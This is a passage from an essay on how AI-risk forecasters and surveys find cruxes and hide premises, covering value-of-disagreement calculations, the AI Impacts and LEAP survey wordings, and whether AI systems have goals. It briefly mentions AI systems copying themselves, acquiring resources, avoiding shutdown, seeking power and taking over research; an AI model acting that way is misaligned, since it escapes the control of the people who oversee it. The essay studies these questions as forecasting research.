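The organizers call AGI a convergent crux because Alice and Bob should expect to disagree less once they know the answer. A crux with a negative VOD is divergent, meaning they should expect to disagree more.

If two people are certain of a premise, the weight is 1 and learning that it is true changes nothing, so VOD is zero. But a premise can also drop out of this ranking when both people have equally serious doubts about it.

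Suppose Priya and Tom belong to opposite halves of the 100 researchers in the earlier example, who all gave AI systems a 90% chance of having goals. Priya puts the overall chance of disaster at 45% and Tom puts it at 9%, a gap of 36 points. Learning whether AI systems have goals would change Priya's estimate by an average of 9 points, more than in the 25% example above, so the question is very informative for her. But they should expect the gap to remain 36 points on average. There is a 90% chance that it will grow to 40 points (50% against 10%) and a 10% chance that it will vanish, and 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 36.

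The same thing happens whatever numbers they choose. When two people give a crux the same probability, the difference between their present estimates is the average of the differences they would have if the crux turned out true and if it turned out false. The gap they should expect after learning the answer therefore can't be smaller than the present one, though it can be larger if they would disagree in opposite directions in the two cases. This also holds for the logarithmic version, because the divergence between two averages is never greater than the average of the divergences. For Priya and Tom, the logarithmic VOD is about −0.013.

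So a premise with equal support on both sides can never be a convergent crux, however important it is and however unsure both sides are. The 2023 results fit this. The median forecasts of the two groups were identical for only three of the 37 questions, and none of the three had a positive median VOD. (The rule applies to pairs of people, so it doesn't guarantee this result for medians.)

One of the three questions was whether researchers would have an in-principle solution to the alignment problem by 2030, meaning one that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. The median probability was 5% in both groups. Such a solution would cut the median concerned participant's estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, but the median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change. Among the questions with an answer by 2030, this was one of the five most informative for the concerned group.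 For the median pair, its VOD was about −2% of their disagreement.

### What the participants disagreed and agreed about

Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of the political response to AI, not because of anything the skeptics had said. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

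The best convergent crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the lab. The median pair started 22.7 points apart. Learning the answer would close about 5% of that gap, or roughly one point, mostly because the concerned person would worry less if evaluators found no such abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a much better crux may not exist when people disagree this strongly, since they would already disagree less if it did.

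Most skeptics, like most concerned participants, expected powerful AI by 2100, but this important agreement didn't come from the search for cruxes. It came from an extra survey about long-term outcomes, which the organizers sent out at one participant's suggestion. Participants estimated the chance that "powerful AI", which outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work, would exist by 2100. The median skeptic said 90% and the median concerned participant 88%. This agreement would have been hard to guess from the groups' fear of AI, which differed by a factor of about 170. Some skeptics, however, thought powerful AI would still lack physical abilities or leave many tasks to people.

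None of the 37 questions was about whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100, and such a question would have done badly as a convergent crux. For a rough illustration, assume that AI can't cause a catastrophe by 2100 unless it is powerful, and treat each group's medians as one person's forecasts. Learning whether powerful AI will arrive would then change the concerned person's estimate by about 4.8 points on average. That gives a VOI of about 0.0125, roughly twice the concerned group's median for its most informative question with an answer by 2030, so the question would rank near the top by information. But the expected gap between the two people would grow slightly, from 19.9 points to 20.1.

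The question was also ineligible because it might not be answered until 2100. The organizers wanted signs that people could check within a few years, which is sensible if the aim is to learn from events. But many premises in the argument for AI risk concern what very advanced systems will be like, and evidence from before 2030 may settle few of them. A near-term deadline excludes these premises whether or not people share them.

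McCaslin and colleagues used a different filter in a related project. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for events that would greatly change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases given an earlier event in the same chain. This rule normally excludes the failure of any premise that the interviewee is more than 90% sure of. For example, someone who is 95% sure that AI systems will have goals could not normally offer "AI systems turn out to have no goals", since they give that only a 5% chance.

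The interviews still served their purpose. Superforecasters rated the resulting questions about events before 2030 as, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The interviews also began with a few minutes of open discussion about what was driving the risk, when an expert could mention a premise too certain to qualify as a crux.

Rosenberg and colleagues partly made up for VOI's weakness by also listing "red flags" and "green flags", events that would greatly raise or lower someone's estimate, however unlikely they are. The median skeptic gave only about a 0.2% chance to a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI before 2030, but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if they happened. VOI gives this event almost no weight because it is so improbable. A list of flags keeps the size of the change, so it could also show how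 much estimates would change if a near-certain premise failed, as long as somebody had thought to ask about that failure.

The choice of participants also helped. Some of the skeptics expected AI to remain more like a tool than an agent, and many doubted that it would develop dangerous goals. As a result, the report discusses at length a premise that Priya and Tom would never have thought to question.

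### Two days without a strong disagreement

In April 2025, two groups published influential and very different accounts of the future of AI. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

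That July, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop for members of both camps. For two days they looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote afterwards for Asterisk, sets out what they agreed on.

The two camps' list of shared views has eleven points. Both thought AI would saturate most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of its abilities, within a few years. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that governments needed more technical expertise. They thought "strong AGI", defined as systems that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before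 2029. This was a close call for the three "AI 2027" authors who signed the list, whose median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

Like the 2023 exercise, the failure to find disagreements suggests that people can have similar expectations for the next few years and still differ enormously about what comes later. The list that followed is a rare example of opponents setting out their shared beliefs in public. It includes only the beliefs they thought to write down, but readers can at least examine those, which they couldn't have done with a list of cruxes.

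### A shared prediction meets the evidence

One belief that both camps shared is already in doubt. They expected that in early 2029 people would still be doing most jobs and "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science."

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and has deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The result shows that certain quantities are far too laborious to compute with ordinary arithmetic. Scott Aaronson discusses it in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar,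 2026) describes the six papers, dated December 4, and their main result, which has a computer-checked proof.

These results show that AI can make first-rate mathematical discoveries, more than two years before the predicted date. The prediction was wrong if mathematics counts as science and finding the proof counts as independent discovery.

Someone could defend the sentence by reading it more narrowly. All three were famous, long-standing problems, so the proofs don't show that AI can decide what is worth investigating. Nor do they show that it can run a research program in biology or physics, where somebody has to do experiments and a computer can't check the answer by logic alone. The authors didn't say whether "independently" covers the choice of problem or whether "science" includes mathematics. But few readers in 2025 would have thought the sentence allowed for a proof of the Riemann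 hypothesis in 2026.

The two days of searching for disagreements could not have exposed this mistake, because both sides were making it. It was discovered because the authors wrote the belief down with a date and later events showed it was wrong. This single example doesn't show that shared beliefs are wrong more often than disputed ones.

The participants in the 2023 exercise also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. One question asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Neither group thought this likely. The median concerned participant gave it a 10% chance and the median skeptic 20%. A panel would still have to judge whether AI supplied the key steps.

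Neither group thought it would matter much for AI risk either. The median skeptic's VOI for the question was zero, and the median concerned participant expected to put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved one of the problems and about 24% if it didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar point about their own view in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They expect AI's effects to be slow because people and institutions take time to adopt it, so they wrote that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their position. A belief both sides share can be badly wrong and still matter little to either side's case. To find out whether it matters, someone has to ask what each side would conclude if the belief were false.

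### Cruxes that only one side recognizes

So far, both sides have agreed on which questions to compare. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the two sides often don't. After Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", wrote a long response to their essay, they said in their newsletter that the cruxes he identified were "quite different from what we consider the cruxes".

Their main example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. Alexander considers this a crux and was surprised that the essay hardly mentioned it. Narayanan and Kapoor do disagree with him, since they doubt it will happen soon. But they think it wouldn't lead to superintelligence even if it did, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI are outside the system and a better design can't remove them. Convincing them that self-improvement is close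 would therefore do little to change their view of where AI is heading. In the terms used above, the gap between their conditional estimates is small, so self-improvement is a crux for Alexander but not a double crux.

Another of their examples concerns how far AI can surpass people at tasks such as prediction and persuasion. Alexander argued that evolution is unlikely to have brought human abilities close to any natural limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they define human ability by what people can do with their tools, including AI, rather than by biology, so better AI can raise human ability too. Both sides appeared to be arguing about how good people can get, but they meant different things by it.

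Narayanan and Kapoor blame a clash of worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading the evidence. They note that two worldviews can contradict each other while each seems almost self-evident to its holders. This is one side's account, and a critic is entitled to think an author has overlooked a crux. Still, their complaint is a reason to ask both sides what would change their minds before calling anything a double crux.

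Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with Alexander also shows how hard it is to find premises by comparing views, even when people don't share them. Narayanan and Kapoor had devoted a whole section of their essay to their idea of human ability, a premise Alexander didn't hold. By their account, he still read their claims as if they shared his own idea. If people can miss a premise that one side has stated and the other rejects, they are even more likely to miss one that both sides hold and neither has stated.

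*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* attributes many disagreements to people thinking in different "primitives", the basic concepts and assumptions from which they build their picture of the world. For example, one person might treat a government's responses to two crises as a single matter of "institutional competence", while another treats them as unrelated. In such cases, the post recommends that each person draw a tree of the considerations behind their forecast, repeatedly asking "why do I think this?", and then put their own probabilities on the other person's tree.

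When Priya does this with Tom's tree, she may find a consideration she had left out of her own. If both left out the premise about goals, swapping trees won't reveal it. They are more likely to find it if they keep asking why they believe what is on their own trees, including the parts they agree on.

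## How a question can carry a premise that no answer denies

All 100 researchers in the invented survey read item 4, which asks for the year takeoff will begin. None of their answers could contradict the premise that takeoff will happen, because naming any year implies it.

### What a question presupposes

A direct answer to a question gives exactly what the question asks for. "In 2031" and "in 2058" are both direct answers to "When will takeoff begin?" A question presupposes a statement when every direct answer to it implies that statement. This question presupposes that takeoff will begin, because any answer that gives a year implies that it will.

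Someone can reply "never", but that corrects the question instead of answering it directly. A form that accepts only a four-digit year can't record it.

Linguists test for presuppositions by negating a sentence, or turning it into a question, and checking whether the suspected statement survives. Take three sentences about Priya:

- Priya knows when takeoff will begin.
- Priya doesn't know when takeoff will begin.
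- Does Priya know when takeoff will begin?

Anyone who says one of these normally takes it for granted that takeoff will begin. Ordinary implications, by contrast, don't carry over when a sentence is negated. "Priya owns a red car" implies that she owns a car, but "Priya doesn't own a red car" does not.

The test has exceptions. "Priya doesn't know when takeoff will begin, because it isn't going to" sounds slightly odd, but people would understand it. A speaker can cancel a presupposition by explicitly denying it, though survey respondents often have no way to do so.

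Yes/no questions can have presuppositions too. If someone asks whether a company has stopped hiding its test results, both "yes" and "no" imply that the company used to hide them. A survey made up entirely of agree/disagree statements can therefore have this problem.

### Conditions, definitions and suggestions

Survey authors can build a premise into a question in several ways, with different effects on a respondent who doubts it.

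| Wording | How the takeoff premise comes in | What someone who expects no takeoff can do |
|---|---|---|
| "In what year will takeoff begin?" | Presupposition | Give a year and seem to accept the premise, or leave a blank |
| "Assume that there will be a takeoff. In what year will it begin?" | Explicit condition | Give a year for the sake of argument |
| "'Takeoff' means a period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Will there be one?" | Definition of the word only | Answer no |
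| "Many experts expect a takeoff. Do you?" | Suggestion | Answer no |

If the question states its condition explicitly, the answer "2045" means "if there is a takeoff, it will begin in 2045". This doesn't commit respondents to predicting a takeoff, and readers can see the assumption. But the answers still don't show how many people think the assumption is false, and anyone who quotes them can easily drop the "if".

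A definition only fixes what a word means in the survey. Zoologists could agree on an exact definition of a unicorn even though no unicorns exist. The problem arises when a later item uses the defined word as if the thing it describes certainly exists.

A suggestion leaves every answer open but can still change which one people choose. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme example from a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave estimates lower by a factor of nearly a million. Everyone could give any number, so the difference came from suggestion, not presupposition. Suggestion can therefore distort a survey's results more than presupposition does, though researchers can detect it more easily by asking different people different versions of the question.

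### Why people answer anyway

If a remark makes sense only when everyone takes a certain thing for granted, listeners usually start taking it for granted. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation in "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979). He contrasted conversation with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after only three balls has made a mistake, and the umpire won't change the count to make it right.

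Listeners adjust what Robert Stalnaker, whose work Lewis was building on, called the common ground. This is what the parties to a conversation take for granted and take each other to take for granted. Suppose a colleague who has never mentioned any family says, "I have to pick up my sister from the airport." Listeners add the sister to the common ground and ask when the flight lands, rather than question whether she exists. Accommodation has limits, and they would react differently to "I have to pick up my submarine." AI safety researchers may accept the premise of a takeoff as easily as they would accept the sister, while other people may react more as they would to the submarine.

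People can accept a statement in this way without believing it. Stalnaker stressed that people often accept things only for the purposes of a conversation, perhaps because objecting would be rude or waste time. In a conversation, they can at least object. A respondent to an online survey who wants to question whether there will be a takeoff can leave the item blank, complain in a comment box if there is one, or abandon the survey.

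Suppose 30 of the 100 researchers privately doubt that there will be a takeoff but, wanting to be helpful, each give the year that seems least implausible. The table would still show 100 answers from 2027 to 2060. Item 4 can hide a premise that all the respondents share or make a disputed premise look shared, and a reader can't tell which has happened from the date range alone.

### A barn that wasn't there and a law that never passed

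The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus tested how a question's presuppositions affect memory in "Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report" (1975). In one experiment, 150 students watched a short film of a car accident and then answered questions about it. Loftus asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn on a country road. The others got the same question without any mention of a barn. There was no barn in the film. A week later, she asked everyone whether they had seen one. Of those whose question had mentioned a barn, 17.3% said yes, compared with 2.7% of the others.

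A second experiment compared questions that presupposed an object with questions that asked about it directly. Another 150 students watched a film, and Loftus divided them into three groups of 50. One group answered questions that presupposed five objects or details that weren't in the film, such as whether they had seen a station wagon parked in front of the barn. A second group answered direct questions, such as whether they had seen a barn. The third answered only the filler questions that all three groups received. A week later, the first group reported seeing the five things 29.2% of the time on average, the second group 15.6% and the third 8.4%.

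The station wagon question resembles item 4 in that a student could correctly answer "no" without denying that there was a barn. It evidently had more effect than a question that asked whether there was a barn. But even in the first group, most answers a week later were correct. Loftus was also studying students' memories of details they had little reason to notice. AI researchers answering questions about their own field probably have firmer views, and the experiments don't measure whether a survey could change them.

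For "Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs" (1980), George Bishop and three colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether they agreed or disagreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. No such law existed. About a third of respondents gave an opinion when the interviewer didn't offer "no opinion" as an option, but about a tenth or fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. *The Washington Post* asked the question again in 1995, and 43% of respondents gave an opinion.

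Agreeing and disagreeing both imply that the law exists, since nobody can repeal or keep a law that was never passed. The respondents may not have been answering at random. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran similar studies with obscure but real laws, thought that many people guess from a law's name what it is about and then answer from their general attitudes. Guessing this way is also accommodation, and a fairly intelligent kind. The answers may reveal something about people's trust in government, but a newspaper would be wrong to report the percentages as views on the Public Affairs Act, which doesn't exist.

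The effect of offering "no opinion" is encouraging for survey authors. Many people who go along with a false presupposition when the form leaves them no alternative will stop when they can easily choose "no opinion" instead.

### Presuppositions behind the presuppositions

The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood held that every question has a presupposition, and that many presuppositions, which he called relative, are answers to earlier questions. A carpenter who measures a plank, for example, presupposes that the tape measure is accurate, and can check it against another one. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), Collingwood argued that anyone who keeps working backwards will reach absolute presuppositions, which don't answer any question. In one of his examples, a doctor can defend a theory about the cause of a disease, but may well get annoyed when asked how medicine knows that diseases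 have causes.

Collingwood thought that absolute presuppositions are neither true nor false, so asking for evidence of them makes no sense. Many philosophers reject this, but little here depends on it, because the premises in the argument for AI risk are relative presuppositions, which can themselves be questioned. "Will there be a takeoff?" and "Will AI systems have goals?" are ordinary questions, and Field asked 111 experts a version of the second. A survey that leaves such questions out could include them.

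Collingwood's picture is still useful because it shows the order in which questions arise. The question of when takeoff will happen arises only for someone who has already supposed that it will. A field can therefore spend years improving its answers to a later question without returning to the earlier one.

In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that opinion polls rest on three assumptions: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that people agree about which questions are worth asking. In his view, pollsters make the third assumption simply by asking everyone the same question.

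Bourdieu's evidence came from the files of French polling institutes. He and his colleagues found more than 200 questions about education from the years after May 1968, when student protests shook the government, and fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963. Pollsters often asked whether politics should be allowed into secondary schools, but rarely whether teaching methods should change. Bourdieu concluded that pollsters asked about education when it became a problem for people in power, and about the parts of it that troubled those people.

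The assumption Bourdieu describes lies behind the act of asking and is not a presupposition in the strict sense. "Takeoff will begin in 2045" doesn't imply that the date of takeoff is worth knowing, and a respondent could give that answer while thinking the survey a waste of time. The assumption is harder to find by reading the items, because each item may be fair and the bias may lie in the choice of topics. Bourdieu recommended looking closely at who declines to answer, since pollsters who drop the "no replies" and recalculate the percentages throw away evidence about what the question meant to people.

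Bourdieu thought that polls serve political interests, but he didn't show that this is true of every survey. His third point doesn't depend on that claim, because even well-meaning researchers with no political aims would have to choose some questions over others.

### "Assume that HLMI will exist"

The best-known survey of AI researchers is a good test of these distinctions because it used several of the methods in the table above. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, invited everyone it could contact who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered $50 for taking part. It got 2,778 responses in October 2023, a response rate of 15%. The group's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of the items.

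Many of the items concern high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A researcher who thinks this will never happen could respond in different ways, depending on the item.

| Item | What it says about HLMI | How someone who expects no HLMI can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Timing, first version | Gives dates 10, 20 and 40 years away and asks how likely HLMI is by then | 0% each time |
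| Timing, second version | Asks how many years it will take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely | Write "never" |
| Long-run impact | Says to assume that HLMI will exist | Only under that assumption |
| Human extinction or similar | Doesn't mention it | Any probability, including 0% |

The second version of the timing item looks much like item 4 of the invented survey, since any number of years implies that HLMI will become likely eventually. But some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", and Grace and colleagues kept these answers. In 2022 they had replaced them with the latest date anyone else gave, which turned a rejection of the premise into a long forecast. In 2023 they used 100 million years instead, and they report that the exact number made no difference to their analysis. So respondents could reject the premise here, but only by writing something the item hadn't asked for.

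The item on long-run impact was stricter, beginning with "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". None of the five options let them say that HLMI would never be built. The item received 2,704 answers, so nearly everyone went along with the assumption.

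Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to take part, although he liked some of them. He objected that not every AI researcher takes HLMI for granted, and that when a question assumes it, almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. He also thought the survey focused on how much to worry, when a careful analysis of each risk would be more useful.

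In the same article, Katja Grace defended asking researchers about existential risk at all, but she didn't address the word "assume". In October 2025 she published a longer defense, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which answers objections about response rates, funding and respondents who drop out, but not this one.

The question is reasonable to defend because it states its assumption as an explicit condition, so respondents could answer without accepting that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Asking what would happen if a technology existed is a normal way to study its risks, and people can plan for a flood without believing that one is coming. The survey also asked when HLMI would be feasible, so respondents could express doubt about the premise there.

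Dietterich is right that respondents can't use the impact item to express doubt that HLMI will ever exist, and that readers may forget the condition. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI will ever exist and, if it does, a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The researcher's overall estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI is 0.2 × 10% = 2%. A headline that omits the condition would report it as 10%, five times too high.

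His stronger claim, that almost any result would be alarming, goes too far. Respondents could have put 0% on the extremely bad outcome, and a median of 0% would have been reassuring. The median was 5%. The assumption of HLMI probably didn't produce that number. Respondents also answered one of three questions about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, without being told to assume HLMI. The medians for those questions were 5%, 10% and 5%, and the means were between 14% and 19%, compared with a mean of 9% for the question that assumed HLMI. If assuming HLMI had inflated people's fears, one would expect that question to have the higher mean, although the questions differ in other ways and the five-way format may have lowered the 9%.

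Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained that the extinction questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Respondents had to supply the mechanism themselves, so two people who both wrote 5% may have been imagining different disasters.

### Two less obvious cases in the same survey

The survey contains a small natural experiment on accommodation. It presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI might do exactly what we ask for instead of what we want. The first question was whether the argument pointed at an important problem. Of 1,322 people, 5% (about 66) answered that it was "not a real problem". The next two questions presupposed that there was a problem, since they were about how valuable it was to work on "this problem" and how hard "this problem" was compared with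 others in AI.

The question about value got 1,321 answers, only one fewer. This doesn't prove much, because someone who sees no real problem can sensibly say that working on it is much less valuable than other work. But 1,274 people also rated how hard the problem was. Even if everyone who stopped before the difficulty question was among the 66, at least a dozen people must have rated the difficulty of a problem they had just called unreal, unless many others skipped the first question and answered the later one. Some of them may have chosen "much easier", as 3% of respondents did, because it was the closest option to a protest.

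AI Impacts at least asked about the premise first, so anyone who reads all the results can see that 5% rejected it. Quoting only the finding that 57% considered the problem harder than other problems in AI leaves that out.

The other case concerns goals. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have certain traits, and 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals". A researcher who thinks that AI systems will have no goals could reject the premise by answering "very unlikely", but somebody who expects systems to pursue goals in predictable ways would give the same answer. The wording also leaves open whether the goals belong to the system or to the person using it. The item measures expectations about surprising behavior fairly well, but the 82% figure doesn't show that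 respondents agree that AI systems will have goals of their own.

Most of these wordings date from the first round in 2016, and AI Impacts has kept them almost unchanged so that it can compare rounds. This is good practice for measuring trends, but it also preserves whatever the survey's designers took for granted in 2016.

### All tasks and all occupations

The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. AI Impacts asked a different, randomly chosen group when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. That group's combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later.

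This is very strange if an occupation is just a collection of tasks, because machines that could do every task could then do every job. The date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and respondents also had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem further away, and AI Impacts got much later dates when it asked about specific jobs in 2016. According to the preprint of the 2023 results, people may also have associated occupations with physical work, or may have been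 thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite an instruction to ignore this.

If AI Impacts had asked only about tasks, readers could have assumed that doing all the tasks amounts to doing all the jobs, and so taken 2047 as the date by which AI would be able to do everyone's job. The answers alone would not have revealed this premise, but the second version of the question did. A similar comparison found that the form of the timing question matters. Respondents who estimated probabilities for given years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those who estimated years for given probabilities put it 17 years away.

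However, changing a question's wording tests only the parts that change. In both the task and the occupation versions, respondents were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor consider adoption one of the main reasons that AI's effects will be slow, so we can learn little from either date about the question they think matters most.

These forecasts are also getting old. The 2023 respondents expected it to take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after three. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026, still used the 2023 round for its survey estimate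 of when HLMI would arrive.

### Slow, moderate or rapid

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. The panel, known as LEAP, includes computer scientists, economists and people who work in AI companies and policy. One of the first survey questions described three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress, and had no option for progress slower than "slow".

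The slow scenario is fairly demanding. AI can write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and plan and book a week's family vacation. In some modern homes, robots can make coffee and load the dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help. But AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and human-run laboratories still produce almost all scientific breakthroughs. The question covers what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not people use it.

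Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that someone who expected AI to stagnate had no suitable option. Bouchard considered the slow scenario close to human-level general intelligence, and worried that calling it "slow" would lead panelists to treat it as the least that could happen. Bouchard noted, as evidence of how much progress the scenario required, that forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect comparable household robots until mid-2032.

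Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied in the comments that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, which would still be "slow" if AI fell short of all three. He said the question wasn't meant to measure extreme possibilities, and that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. Other LEAP questions let people predict very little progress. One asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put this at only 30%, while another quarter put it at 81%. Murphy also reported that some panelists had the opposite complaint to Bouchard's, because they thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

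Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that the answers didn't suggest that panelists found the slow scenario too ambitious, since they gave it a fairly low share. He conceded that the survey could have included an option for progress "falling behind all of the three". Bouchard replied that nobody can rule out an effect of wording by looking at answers to one version of a question. If either a high or a low share for "slow" would show that panelists weren't misled, then no result could count against the wording. This objection seems right, and testing for an effect would have required giving a random half of the panel a second version of the question.

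Murphy is also right about the logic. The question asks for the "best matching" scenario, so it doesn't presuppose that AI will reach even the slow one. It only suggests that the slow scenario is a sensible lower limit. A panelist could reject that limit and still answer honestly, but the answer wouldn't show it. If one panelist expects AI to stall completely and another expects exactly the slow scenario, both will favor "slow". They could explain their different expectations in the written reasons that LEAP also collected, which Bouchard thought were the best part of the report.

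Leaving out a "less than slow" option was harmless if AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, because that option would have meant AI getting worse. But if the scenario described something close to human-level intelligence, the question left out a large range of ordinary possibilities. Panelists and critics read the paragraph both ways, so the question set a different lower limit for different people.

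The wording caused a second problem, unrelated to the missing option. Panelists were asked to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow", and the institute at first reported these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. But a panelist should write 30% for "slow" whether they are certain that 30% of the panel will choose it or merely think that's the most likely share. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* analyzed the mistake, and by early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report. One of the panel's forecasters admitted to misreading the question in the same way.

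AI has since found proofs of famous mathematical conjectures, which goes beyond the slow scenario's picture of research, though household robots still have far to go. An option for slower progress may therefore turn out to be unnecessary for describing 2030. It would still have been useful in 2025, when the institute wanted to know what experts believed, because some who favored "slow" may have expected much less progress than that scenario described.

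## What the words "goals", "agents" and "takeoff" assume

A noun in a question can limit the answers as much as a missing option can. "Goals", "agents" and "takeoff" are common words in the debate about AI risk, and people who answer a question containing one of them usually also accept several claims about AI. Critics dispute nearly all of these claims. Defenders reply that the words are convenient labels for things we have good reason to expect, and in some cases the defenders are probably right.

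### Goals

Grace and colleagues asked whether some AI systems would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals" but did not specify whose goals they meant. A respondent who takes them to be the system's own and answers "likely" accepts that the system will steer towards some outcome and keep doing so when circumstances change. The respondent also accepts that this outcome is in some sense separate from the system's training and its latest instructions.

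The separateness is the most doubtful part. Suppose someone tells an AI assistant to book a flight and, an hour later, to cancel it. One observer might say that the assistant had the goal of booking and then the goal of canceling. Another might say that it had one goal throughout, to do as it was told. A third might say that training and instructions explain everything it did, so the word "goal" adds nothing. The argument for AI risk depends on an aim that survives an attempt to change it. If a new instruction were always enough to replace a bad aim, people could correct most mistakes as they noticed them.

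Grace and colleagues asked about eleven possible traits of future AI systems, and only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below "even chance". In Carlsmith's argument, power-seeking follows fairly directly from having goals. Many respondents may have had a weaker sense of "goals" in mind, or they may have rejected the step from goals to power or expected developers to block it. The percentages are consistent with all three explanations.

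In its trial interviews, AI Impacts had people say aloud what they thought each question meant. That should catch confusing wording. It is less likely to catch a word that two people find clear but understand differently.

Some people think that goals follow from intelligence alone. They rely on mathematical results called coherence arguments, which show that anyone with inconsistent preferences can lose out by their own standards. For example, a traveler might pay a dollar to swap a bus ticket for a train ticket, another to swap the train ticket for a plane ticket, and a third to swap the plane ticket for a bus ticket. The traveler ends up with a bus ticket again and three dollars less.

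Someone who avoids all such losses chooses as if maximizing expected utility. They act as if every outcome had a numerical value, its utility, and they always took the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. A very capable AI would presumably avoid the traveler's mistake, so it would look like a maximizer, and a maximizer sounds like something with a goal.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that the last step fails because any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, suppose a robot only twitches left, right, left, and its utility function gives one point for each twitch that matches that sequence. The robot scores three, and any other sequence of three twitches would score two or less. It therefore maximizes its utility, although it isn't trying to achieve anything. We can construct a utility function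 like this for every possible sequence, so we can't tell whether a system has goals from the fact that it maximizes some utility function.

Shah argued only that intelligence by itself doesn't imply goals. He left aside the separate claim that people are likely to build AI systems that have goals. He agreed that nobody would build an intelligent robot that just twitches, but pointed out that this is a fact about people and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

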